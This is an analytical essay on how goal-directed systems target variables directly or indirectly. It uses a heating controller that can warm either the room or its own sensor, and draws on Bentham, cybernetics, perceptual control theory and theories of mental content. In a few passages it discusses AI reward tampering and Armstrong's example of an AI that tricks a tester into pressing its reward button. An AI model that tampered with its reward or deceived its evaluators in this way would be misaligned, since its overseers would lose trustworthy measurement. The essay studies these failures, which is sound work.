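# Direct and indirect targeting of variables by goal-directed systems

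## What it means to target a variable

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour an observer can explain or predict from an outcome that the system tends to bring about. People are goal-directed systems, and according to Tugby's *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of goals and functions, snake plants and thermostats arguably are too. Every such system changes many things as it runs. Some of these changes are its goals, some are means to its goals, and others are side effects. Philosophers have long used this distinction to classify human actions, and researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to machines, though they disagree about what, if anything, makes it apply to a machine.

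A heating controller is meant to warm a room to 20 degrees, and the room stays at 10 without heating. A sensor on the wall measures the temperature and sends the controller a reading. The controller can do nothing, heat the room to 20, or warm only the sensor, so that the reading goes to 20 while the room stays at 10. Heating the room deducts 0.3 points from the controller's score, warming the sensor deducts 0.1, and doing nothing deducts none. There are two versions of this controller. The *room controller* gets 1 point when the room is at 20, and the *reading controller* gets 1 point when the reading is 20. Each chooses the option that gives it the highest score after deductions.

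| Action | Room | Reading | Room controller's score | Reading controller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat the room | 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Warm the sensor | 10 | 20 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

When all three options are available, the room controller heats the room and the reading controller warms its sensor. In a house where the controller cannot warm its own sensor, the bottom row does not apply. The two columns of scores are then identical, so both controllers heat the room. As long as the sensor works and the controllers cannot tamper with it, nobody can tell the two apart by looking at records of actions, temperatures or fuel bills.

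The two controllers behave differently when warming the sensor directly is possible and carries a smaller penalty than heating the room. If warming the sensor carried a penalty of 0.4, the reading controller would score only 0.6 that way and would keep heating the room, as the other controller does.

### Two senses of "direct"

The word "direct" has two meanings in the claim that the room controller targets the room's temperature directly, while the reading controller changes it only indirectly. Only one of these meanings is worth arguing about.

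One meaning of direct targeting concerns the causal route to the variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) counts one variable as a direct cause of another if it makes a difference to it without acting through any other variable in the model, and adds that this depends on which variables the model contains. In its example of a gas grill, the gas level affects the flame, and the flame cooks the meat, so the gas level is an indirect cause of the cooking. If the model omits the flame, the gas level becomes a direct cause. Similarly, a heating controller warms the air through a relay, a burner, a pump and a radiator, and a more detailed description could include more steps. Every system acts through intermediate causes, so the length of the route depends on how finely someone describes the chain.

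The other meaning concerns whether the system changes a variable for that variable's own sake or for the sake of something further on. This is the disputed distinction, and describing the relays and pumps in more detail does not remove it.

Jeremy Bentham distinguished ways a person can intend an outcome in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, first published in 1789. His example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. Bentham keeps the death fixed and varies what Tyrrel had in mind. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag but saw that he was just as likely to kill the king, the death was only "obliquely" intentional, because he foresaw it but was not motivated by it. If he killed the king in order to rob the body, the death was "mediately" intentional. If he hated the king and wanted nothing beyond the killing, the death was "ultimately"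 intentional.

These definitions imply a counterfactual test. If the event would still have been enough to motivate an agent who expected it to lead to nothing else, it was an end. If it would no longer have motivated the agent, it was a means. A side effect didn't motivate the agent in the first place.

The same terms carry over to systems in general:

- An *end* is a variable the system targets directly: it changes the variable because that variable's own value is what it is after.
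- A *means* is a variable it targets indirectly: it changes the variable because doing so changes something else it is after.
- A *side effect* is a change that contributes nothing to what the system is after, even if anyone could have foreseen it.

(Bentham's own "directly" is wider than direct targeting. It covers ends and means together, and contrasts both with the oblique.)

When the sensor is out of reach, both controllers heat the room, but the test gives a different result for each. The room controller's end is a warm room, and the rise in the reading is a side effect. It may use an earlier reading as evidence that the room is cold, but it gains nothing when the reading rises. The reading controller's end is a higher reading, and it warms the room as a means to that. If the warmth had not reached the sensor, this controller would have given up 0.3 and gained nothing. In both houses,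 the burner fires, the air warms and the reading rises in exactly the same way. The condensation on the window also clears, which is a side effect in either case.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph makes this easier to keep straight. Write $A$ for the controller's action, $T$ for the room's temperature, $S$ for the sensor's reading, $U$ for the utility (the score after costs) and $c(A)$ for the cost of the action. The whole example then fits in a few equations:

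$$T = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if } A = \text{heat the room} \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if } A = \text{warm the sensor} \\ T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$U_{\text{room}} = \mathbf{1}[T = 20] - c(A) \qquad U_{\text{reading}} = \mathbf{1}[S = 20] - c(A)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and for 0 when it does not.

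The graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a *parent* of the variable at the head, and a chain of arrows that all point the same way is a *directed path*. The graphs of both controllers have the arrows $A \to T$, $T \to S$ and $A \to S$, as well as $A \to U$ for the costs. They differ only in that the room controller has $T \to U$ where the reading controller has $S \to U$.

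For the reading controller, two routes lead from the action to the reward: $A \to T \to S \to U$, which goes through the room, and $A \to S \to U$, which bypasses it. For the room controller, the only route is $A \to T \to U$. Its action still affects the reading, but no arrow leads out of the reading, so a change in the reading can only be a side effect. There is no arrow from $S$ to $T$ because warming the sensor does not warm the room. The graph does not show magnitudes, so it does not show that bypassing the room takes less effort.

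Arrows get their meaning from interventions. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, while everything else in the model works as before. In the graph, this means deleting the arrows that point into the variable. If a tenant holds a hairdryer to the sensor until it reads 20, the room stays at 10. If the tenant instead brings the room to 20 with a stove, the reading rises to 20 as well. An intervention can change only the variables downstream of it, which is how interventions distinguish causation from correlation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example that seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but switching on a smoke machine does not. The controller's third option has the same effect as the tenant's hairdryer, but comes from inside the system.

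A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with extra nodes for a system's decisions and its utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to work out which variables an optimal system would gain by influencing. One example is a recommender that chooses posts for a user in order to get clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, without polarising the user into clicking more predictably. The user's opinion lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so it could serve as a means, as the room does for the reading controller.

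In these diagrams, an arrow into a decision marks what the system can observe when it decides. An earlier reading has an arrow into the heating controller's action. The room's temperature does not, so it is a *hidden state* (many papers call it a latent variable), which the party in question cannot observe and must infer. Levine describes the world as being in some state $z_t$ at time $t$, with the system receiving only an observation $x_t$, a noisy and lossy function of that state. Whether a variable is hidden depends on the party. The room's temperature is hidden from a controller that has one sensor, but a tenant with a good thermometer may be able to observe it.

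### Proxies and whose goal is in question

A *proxy* is an observable quantity that someone optimises in place of a hidden state with which it is normally correlated. For example, people who install heating want a warm room but have to work with a temperature reading. Whether a quantity is a proxy depends on what somebody wanted, but it does not follow that a system's target depends on this too.

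Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. If the builders wanted an honest verdict, the AI has gamed a proxy. But if the tester is a government inspector and the builders just want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software with the same behaviour has done what they hoped for. Armstrong concludes that "wireheading", roughly the seizing of a measurement in place of the thing it measures, is not a natural category and exists only relative to some desired goal. That seems right about proxies, but it does not follow that a system's target also depends on what its builders want. In both cases the AI targets the button press, and only the builders' wishes differ.

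Something the builders want as a means can also become an end for the system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want because they believe they lead to those things. Even the room controller's end, 20 degrees, is a means for its owner, who presumably wants to be comfortable.

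The boundary between a measurement and the variable it measures may also be unclear. In a follow-up essay, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI tasked with raising air pressure. Building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air would clearly manipulate the measurement, while building one dome around the planet would clearly raise the pressure. But the small domes could grow and merge, so Armstrong concludes that some cases must be ambiguous. The same problem arises with room temperature if a system heats a box around the sensor, then an alcove, then half the room.

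One reader replied in the comments that no reasonably simple utility function would lead a system to build medium-sized domes. The heating example supports this if the cost rises with the volume of air to warm. A controller that targets the sensor reading would heat only the smallest box of air that changes the reading, while one that targets the room's temperature would receive no reward until the whole room was warm. There is a continuous range of actions between these two, but the aims remain distinct, at least in a model where someone has already specified them.

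### What is in dispute

Real systems seldom have their aims written down. A wall thermostat may contain a switch and a metal strip that bends with the temperature, but it has no rule that gives it a score of 1 when the room is at 20 degrees. What fact about such a device makes the room's temperature its target, rather than its reading of that temperature?

Reaching an outcome cannot be what makes it a target, since a system can be directed at an outcome it never reaches. A heating system may be working towards a warmer room even if an open window keeps the room at 14 degrees all night. Similarly, Tugby points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Perhaps there is no fact about targets beyond the mechanisms involved. Tugby traces to the philosopher Ernest Nagel the view that scientists may talk freely of goals but could in principle replace all such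 talk with talk of mechanisms. Tugby himself argues that nature contains real end-directed powers. To show the appeal of that idea, he quotes Feser's example of a difference between a target and a side effect where nobody has a plan in mind. The DNA of bears makes them large and furry, and therefore good mascots for football teams, but only the size and fur look like something the DNA is directed at.

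A system's behaviour doesn't by itself determine which variable it targets. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. For example, a controller that warms its sensor may be a reading controller with an accurate model, or a room controller with a false model on which warming the sensor warms the room. The room controller would calculate a score of 0.9 for warming the sensor and 0.7 for heating, so it would make the same choice as the reading controller while targeting a different variable.

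Levine also imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then turns up the air conditioner whenever the temperature drops, making the room even colder. Neither the room temperature nor the thermostat's reading ends up at the set temperature, so the example doesn't settle which of the two the thermostat was targeting. If anything, it casts doubt on how much of a goal the thermostat had.

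Even an engineer who can choose the target freely faces a problem when the intended variable is hidden. To build a room controller, the engineer must somehow reward it for a warm room. If the reading is the only available evidence about the room, and the engineer bases the reward on it, the specification describes a reading controller, whatever the engineer intended. Formal theories can describe both kinds of controller. Levine sets out one tradition, from economics, in which utility attaches to whole histories of the world, including hidden states, and so can describe the room controller. Another, from theoretical neuroscience, gives the system a preferred distribution over the observations it receives. Taken literally, this kind of goal describes the reading controller.

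The choice makes no practical difference until the easier route becomes available. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses that route in systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward. A computer program calculates the reward, and a system that seeks to maximise it may have an incentive to tamper with the program or its output. A system without access to the program is like a controller that cannot reach its sensor. If someone later gives it access, no one can tell from its earlier behaviour which of the two controllers it resembles.

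## Feedback controllers and what they hold steady

A wall thermostat contains no scoring rule that states its goal. Several scientists and philosophers have therefore tried to infer the goal from its behaviour, especially how it corrects errors. Their accounts explain well enough why a thermostat seems to have a goal, but are less helpful in deciding whether that goal concerns the room's temperature or the sensor's reading.

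### Purpose as the correction of error

The classic statement of the idea is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They set out to classify the behaviour of any object, living or not, by comparing its inputs with its outputs, without examining its internal workings. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

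"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague and relies on examples to clarify it. A clock runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. Pursuing a target is part of how a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works, but not part of how a gun works, since someone can either aim a gun or fire it at random.

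Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In a system with negative feedback, the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, so a movement that would carry it past the goal shrinks or reverses. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in their sense, because it is over too quickly for new information about the frog to alter it. Since the gap exists in the present, this account avoids the chief complaint against teleology, which was that it required future events to act on the present.

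Feedback does not guarantee that a system reaches its goal. The essay describes a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it swings too far one way, it receives a stronger push back and overshoots the other way. When each swing is larger than the last, the machine misses the light altogether. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum carry a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

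On the 1943 definition, the machine's goal is contact with the luminous object, but the machine steers by the direction and intensity of the light that arrives from the object. Rosenblueth and colleagues write of "signals from the goal", as if the signals and the goal always went together. If someone hung a brighter lamp beside the target, the machine would presumably turn towards the lamp. The definition does not settle whether the machine would then have missed its goal or found it. The same ambiguity arises for a controller whose sensor is warm in a cold room.

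### A state kept up despite disturbance

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that talk of mechanisms could in principle replace talk of goals, and he wanted a definition of goal-directedness that did not depend on how anyone interprets the behaviour. Tugby sets out Nagel's formal definition, which concerns a system $S$ in an environment $E$ and a state $G$ that $S$ can be in. A *primary variation* is a change in one part of $S$ that would take it out of $G$ if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed towards $G$ if, over some range of primary variations, its other parts change in a way that keeps it in $G$ or brings it back. Changes in the environment can also count as disturbances.

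This definition depends on two properties. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it makes up for disturbances along the way. William James illustrated persistence in 1890 with a parable that Marken retells in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Iron filings move towards a magnet as reliably as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way past the wall. Marken uses the parable against the 1943 essay, which is a little unfair because Rosenblueth and colleagues also required a system to correct errors.

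The heating controller has both properties. When the weather turns colder, it runs the heater harder and the room hardly cools, and it can bring the room to temperature from a cold start or with a door open. But a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push, and a pendulum returns to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel did not want to attribute goals to these, so he added that the variables involved must be suitably independent of one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this requirement somewhat obscure, but thinks it is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. The alternative is to count the ball as goal-directed, but only slightly. Nagel already held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on the range of disturbances a system can absorb, and the ball's range is tiny because it cannot return once it is outside the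 bowl. Tugby wonders why this answer would not be acceptable.

A more awkward gap in Nagel's definition is that it doesn't settle which state a controller maintains. $G$ has to be a state of $S$, so the answer depends on where $S$ ends, and a thermostat fits the definition with either of two boundaries. If $S$ is the whole heated house, $G$ can be "the room is at 20 degrees", which the house maintains through changes in the weather. If $S$ is only the thermostat, the room is part of its environment, and $G$ is the thermostat's own reading.

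### The empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler criticized accounts of this type in 1963, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces the argument to the present. Observers who have watched a kind of system succeed can say which outcomes it tends to reach. But many systems seldom or never reach their goals, and sometimes the goal object does not exist. Okasha gives the example of a salmon returning to a stream that has dried up. The stream sends out no signals, so feedback from it cannot direct the fish there.

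An account of goal-directed behaviour that doesn't require success is open to Scheffler's other objection, that the same behaviour fits many goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, it may be waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour is equally consistent with waiting for a bird.

The natural reply is to consider what each system would do if conditions were different. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it and keep chasing it when it dodged. Similarly, the heating system would bring the house to 20 degrees if someone shut the open window.

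Scheffler objected that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, yet it is not crouching at the mousehole for the sake of cream. The conditional therefore wrongly implies that cream is a goal of the crouching. Tugby adds cases in which the conditional fails to identify a goal that the cat does have. If the cat's owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

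Philosophers ran into the same difficulties when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen under various conditions, and Tugby uses that debate to predict how the repairs will go. One can require the cat to keep the relevant psychological and physical properties for long enough to act, which deals with the salmon example. But something outside the cat could still get in its way without changing the cat. One can then add that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. But nobody can list all the possible obstacles, and if an obstacle is defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the claim becomes trivially true. Tugby does not conclude that every definition of this sort must fail.

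The room's temperature and the sensor's reading are rival candidates for the controller's goal, just as the mouse and the bird are. To tell which one it targets, we can ask what the controller would do if its sensor were wrong. Here, at least, we can work out the answer with algebra.

### What the loop holds steady

William T. Powers, who trained as a physicist and engineer, built a general theory of behaviour, now called perceptual control theory, on the algebra of control. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection that opens with two papers from 1960, he argues that organisms control what they perceive and vary their actions as needed. For example, a cup of tea gets lighter with every sip, so the drinker's muscles must do something slightly different each time to produce the same perceived result.

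A small model of the heating controller illustrates the claim. Let $v$ be the room's temperature and $d$ the temperature it would have without heating. The heater adds $o$ degrees. The sensor's reading $p$ is too high by an error $b$, and the controller compares $p$ with a setpoint $r$. The *gain* $G$ is the amount of heat the controller supplies per degree of difference.

$$v = o + d \qquad p = v + b \qquad o = G(r - p)$$

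Each quantity depends on the others, all at the same time, so the equations have to be solved together:

$$p = \frac{Gr + d + b}{1 + G} \qquad v = p - b = \frac{Gr + d - Gb}{1 + G}$$

With a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 100, the loop settles at these values:

| Conditions | Heater adds | Room | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day, accurate sensor ($d = 10$, $b = 0$) | 9.90 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Cold day, accurate sensor ($d = 0$, $b = 0$) | 19.80 | 19.80 | 19.80 |
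| Mild day, sensor 2 degrees too high ($d = 10$, $b = 2$) | 7.92 | 17.92 | 19.92 |

An unheated room would be 10 degrees colder on the cold day than on the mild day. The heated room is only 0.10 degrees colder, because the heater's output doubles. The room stays slightly below 20 degrees because the heater's output depends on the remaining error, and the heater would switch off if there were none. If the sensor reads 2 degrees too high, however, the controller cuts the heat until the reading is only 0.02 degrees above where it was, and the room cools by 1.98 degrees.

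A weather disturbance of one degree changes the room's temperature by $1/(1+G)$, or about 0.01 of a degree. A sensor error of one degree changes it by $-G/(1+G)$, or about −0.99. The sizes of these two fractions always add up to 1, so raising the gain makes the room less sensitive to the weather and more sensitive to sensor error by the same amount. At a gain of 1, the controller would remove only half of the weather's effect, but the 2-degree sensor error would change the room's temperature by only 1 degree.

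All of this assumes that the loop settles. If the heater jumped straight to the output in the third equation, a reading of 10 would produce 1,000 degrees of heat, the resulting reading of 1,010 would produce 99,000 degrees of cooling, and the swings would keep growing like those of the machine that misses its light. Marken notes that a controller with a higher gain must respond more slowly. For the loop to settle in this model, the heater must move less than about 2 per cent of the way towards the required output at each step.

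Marken's equations include disturbances but have no term for sensor error, because they set the perceptual signal equal to the variable in the world. In those equations, holding the perception steady is the same as holding the world steady, and Marken describes a thermostat as keeping the room's temperature constant. Adding the sensor error term $b$ makes the two different. Powers is then right about this controller, because the loop cancels disturbances to the room's temperature but lets sensor errors change it.

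The loop can warm its own sensor without anything resembling a plan to do so. Suppose the heater stands close to the sensor, and for every degree it adds to the room, the sensor gets an extra half-degree. On the mild day, the reading then settles at 19.93 and the room at 16.62. The reading controller described earlier takes whichever of two actions has the lower cost, but a feedback loop only compares the reading with the setpoint. It cuts the heat as the reading approaches 20, regardless of how the warmth reached the sensor.

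Powers used the term "objectivized side effects" for what happens in the environment while a system controls its perceptions. In Marken's example, a pilot controls the pitch, roll and yaw shown on the cockpit display, and the aircraft's actual attitude is a side effect. By Bentham's test, the attitude is a means rather than a side effect, because it lies on the causal path from the controls to the display. The room is likewise a means for the reading controller.

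Pilots are also a problem for the simplest form of Powers's view, because a pilot who learns that a display is faulty will stop relying on it. Powers explains complex behaviour by a hierarchy of loops, so he can reply that the pilot is now controlling a more complex perception, built from other instruments and the view outside. Whether a sufficiently complex perception is about the aircraft depends on what determines the content of an internal state, and the loop equations don't specify that.

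### The test for the controlled variable

A control system has many effects and controls only some of them. Powers devised a procedure for finding out which, known as the test for the controlled variable:

1. Guess at a variable that the system may be holding steady.
2. Work out how far some disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough not to overwhelm the system, and measure how far the variable moves.
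4. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess. If it moves much less, check that the system's own actions made the difference.
5. Repeat with other disturbances and other guesses, to rule out variables that merely accompany the controlled one.

Suppose an experimenter tries this test on the heating controller, with a 10-degree fall in the outdoor temperature as the disturbance. The heater's output rises from 9.90 to 19.80, so the controller isn't holding the output steady. Without the extra heat, the room would cool by 10 degrees, but it cools by only 0.10, so the room temperature passes the test. The reading passes too, with the same figures. More cold days, open doors or crowds of visitors can't show which of the two the controller is holding steady, because all these disturbances affect the reading through the room temperature.

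The experimenter needs a disturbance that affects only the reading, such as a lamp that warms the sensor by 2 degrees. If the controller did not respond, the reading would rise by 2 degrees and the room temperature would stay the same. When the controller responds, the reading rises by only 0.02 degrees and the room cools by 1.98 degrees. The reading passes the test again, but the room temperature fails badly because the controller's own response changed it.

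If nobody can interfere with the sensor, and the room temperature and the reading never differ for any other reason, the test cannot show which of them the controller is controlling. The distinction is still real, because the mechanism determines what would happen if the sensor were wrong, and an engineer could work that out from the wiring.

The test also cannot separate the reading from anything that varies in step with it, such as the bend in a metal strip or the current in a wire. If the wire picks up interference on its way to the controller, the signal that arrives will stay near its setpoint while the temperature at the sensor drifts. Introducing disturbances further along this path moves the apparent target inwards, until it reaches the signal that the controller compares with the setpoint. This will happen with every loop of this design, so the result is a fact about feedback in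 general and reveals little about what this particular controller targets.

Biologists have done a version of the lamp experiment. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright took their goal to be a constant level of light, because experimenters can establish this with artificial lights, and the behaviour's function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. Artificial light separates the light level from the benefit, and the plankton follow the light. It does not separate the light in the water from the signal in the plankton's receptors, so anyone who agrees with Powers would want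 to say that the goal is a steady signal.

### Whether the controller is making a mistake

Tenants whose house is cold because of a faulty sensor think their heating has gone wrong, not that it has achieved its goal. On this view, the controller's goal was always a warm room, and the false reading caused it to make a mistake.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) present a theory of biological goals in which this situation is normal. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, which an injury normally exposes. They have no receptors for injuries themselves. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a *marker*, a physical entity that indicates the presence of something that may require action. A fatty plaque inside an artery can expose the same sequence without a wound, and the resulting clot can block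 the artery. Hill and colleagues count this as a mistake because the goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous blood loss. Mimicry also exploits markers. The young of parasitic birds sing like the host's own chicks, and the host feeds them.

Another of their examples, closer to a thermostat, is how mammals stop eating. They stop partly because the stomach stretches, which happens long before nutrients reach the tissues. An animal that ate until its tissues were well supplied would overeat for hours, so it has to use a quicker signal, even though the purpose of eating is to supply the tissues.

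The theory shows that we can't conclude, as people often do, that a signal is a system's goal just because the system responds only to that signal. Every system needs signals to respond to distant facts. But the theory doesn't establish that the controller's goal is the room rather than the reading. Hill and colleagues define a marker so that one thing can be a marker for another only if the organism's behaviour is already directed towards that other thing. Calling the reading a marker for the room therefore assumes that the controller's behaviour is directed towards the room. Wright could accept the same facts about eating and say that a full stomach is the goal and nourishment is the function.

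For organisms, Hill and colleagues have a starting point that does not depend on anyone's opinion, since an animal will die if its blood fails to clot or it fails to eat. A thermostat that fails to heat a cold room is not harmed in a comparable way. The tenant suffers, and the thermostat fails by the tenant's standard. The earlier case of the AI that tricks its tester into pressing a button shows why such standards don't determine a system's target. Tugby reports another example, from a later paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a weapon's organisation directs it towards killing innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

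Keeping the room at 20 degrees might be the controller's own goal if goals are dispositions. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction even when boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent one. Tugby suggests that goals may be real powers of this kind, which a system can have without ever exercising them successfully. A bird of prey could have the goal of killing its victims even if it only ever wounded them because their strange shadows disoriented it. Perhaps the controller likewise has a power to keep the room at 20 degrees, and the faulty sensor interferes with that power.

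But the controller could equally be said to have a power to keep its reading at 20. That power works perfectly even when the sensor is faulty, and it warms the room whenever the sensor is accurate. The bird example is persuasive because it stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill. The controller example stipulates no goal, so we can classify the sensor error as interference only if we have already decided that the goal is to control the room's temperature. If goals are real powers, there may be a fact about which variable the controller targets even when the room's temperature and the reading never differ. Tugby's account allows for such a fact but provides no way to discover it.

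A loop with one sensor seems better described as controlling the sensor's reading than the room's temperature. It keeps the reading near 20 even if the sensor is inaccurate, whereas the claim that it keeps the room near 20 has to be corrected for sensor error. The corrected target is 20 minus the error, which is just the room temperature at which the reading is 20.

### One mechanism or many

Jonathan Bennett would deny that the thermostat has either goal. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he entertains the idea that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so. But a single mechanism explains everything that this goal-based account does. The switch closes when the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70, and we can explain this without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett holds that when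 one goal-based account matches one mechanical account in this way, the mechanical account should prevail and the goal-based account is false.

Bennett's *unity condition* says that explanations in terms of goals are legitimate only if they bring together a class of episodes that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A hungry animal runs, climbs, digs or keeps still in response to various sights, smells and sounds, but in each case it has evidence that this is a way to get food. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue may also seem to be pursuing a goal. Bennett expects that thoughtful people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if it turned out that one simple mechanism linked the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue.

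The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, under Bennett's condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies could have no intentions in catching them. Bennett accepts this if one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, but he says the creature meets the condition if many different clues lead to the same movement. Donald Davidson had worried that a system could lose its goals when scientists discovered its mechanism. Bennett replied that it matters only whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. He also treats the condition as a matter of degree.

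Bennett sets a higher standard for goal-directed systems than this report does. He asks whether a system has thoughts that guide it to its goals, but people can predict a thermostat's behaviour from the outcome it tends to bring about even if it has no thoughts. His argument does show that talk of goals adds nothing to the explanation of a simple loop, since someone who knows the three equations learns nothing more from hearing that the controller's goal is a reading of 20.

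His example also implies, though he does not say so, that the two sentences describe slightly different patterns. The goal-based sentence is about the temperature of the room, and the mechanical one is about the temperature of the thermostat. If the thermostat hangs above a radiator, the claim about the room becomes false but the claim about the thermostat remains true, so the mechanical sentence holds in more cases.

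The unity condition suggests when the room belongs in the explanation. A controller might draw on several thermometers, the fuel bill and complaints from the tenant, and respond by firing the boiler, closing a vent or reporting a broken window. These actions might have no single kind of signal or movement in common. But each would be a sensible way to warm the room, given the evidence, and an explanation that left out the room would miss this pattern. Even then, one could ask whether the controller's goal was a warm room or only an estimate that the room was warm.

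## Whether a goal state represents the world or the signal

A controller may act only on a temperature estimate in its memory, computed from several thermometers and the tenant's complaints, but that estimate could still be about the room. People who want a warm room also act on states of their own brains, and nobody concludes that they want a brain state. This suggests that a system targets whatever its internal goal state represents. In a feedback loop, the goal state is the setpoint together with the signal that the loop compares with it. A controller that lets the room cool because its sensor reads too high has made a mistake if the setpoint and signal represent the room's temperature, but has succeeded if they represent the sensor's reading.

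The proposal needs an account of what makes a state about one thing and not another. On the "crude causal theory", a mental state represents whatever causes states of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this makes error impossible. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper caused your state, so the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and that you made no mistake. The same would be true of any apparent mistake, because anything that causes a state would be among the things it represents.

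Another problem, which philosophers call the *distality problem*, remains even without the theory. A cow reflects light, which forms a cow-shaped pattern on your retina. The pattern triggers signals in your optic nerve, and these cause you to think of a cow. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks why the thought is about the cow and not about the pattern, when both reliably cause it. In ordinary cases, the thought is obviously about the object. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if they had seen only a pattern on their own retinas. It is harder to find a natural fact that makes the thought about the object. The same fact might settle whether the controller's signal is about the room or the reading.

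### Content from function

According to teleological theories of content, this fact lies in biological functions. On the usual definition, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured traits of that type in the past. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive and reproduce, so only the pumping is a function. A trait can have a function it fails to perform, as when a diseased pineal gland can no longer secrete melatonin. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something and still occur when that thing is absent, which makes error possible.

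Fred Dretske argued in 1986 that appealing to function does not always settle what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have been misled if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but the magnets have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that nothing decides between these descriptions when an organism has only one way of detecting a thing.

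The same problem arises in a more complicated animal, the toad. As Garson describes it, worms reliably activate a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain, the T5(2) cells, and the toad then tries to catch the worm. On Karen Neander's theory, such a state represents worms if some mechanism has the function of producing it in response to worms. Toads whose cells responded to worms ate better, so the mechanism has that function. But a worm can affect the cells only through a worm-shaped pattern on the retina. The cells of ancestral toads responded to those patterns too, and these responses contributed to the same meals. The mechanism therefore also has the function of activating the cells in response to worm-shaped patterns.

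(There is a separate dispute about which property of the worm the toad represents. Neander's answer is a small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, and others prefer "worm" or "edible snack". All of these answers place the object outside the toad.)

Neander's solution relies on an asymmetry between means and ends. Let $R$ be the internal state, $C$ the distant cause and $P$ a nearer one. The state represents $C$ and not $P$ if:

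1. selection favoured the system for producing $R$ in response to $C$; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing $R$ in response to $P$, this was because responding to $P$ was a means of responding to $C$, and not the other way round.

The toad responds to the worm by responding to the pattern on its retina, and not the other way around, so the cells represent the worm.

Peter Schulte objected to a later version of this solution, in which Neander says that the nearer cause carries information about the more distant one, but not vice versa. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that catch only the red ones because toads need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so on Neander's account the toad's state should represent potassium-rich food. This conflicts with her view that perceptual states represent visible surfaces rather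 than hidden chemistry.

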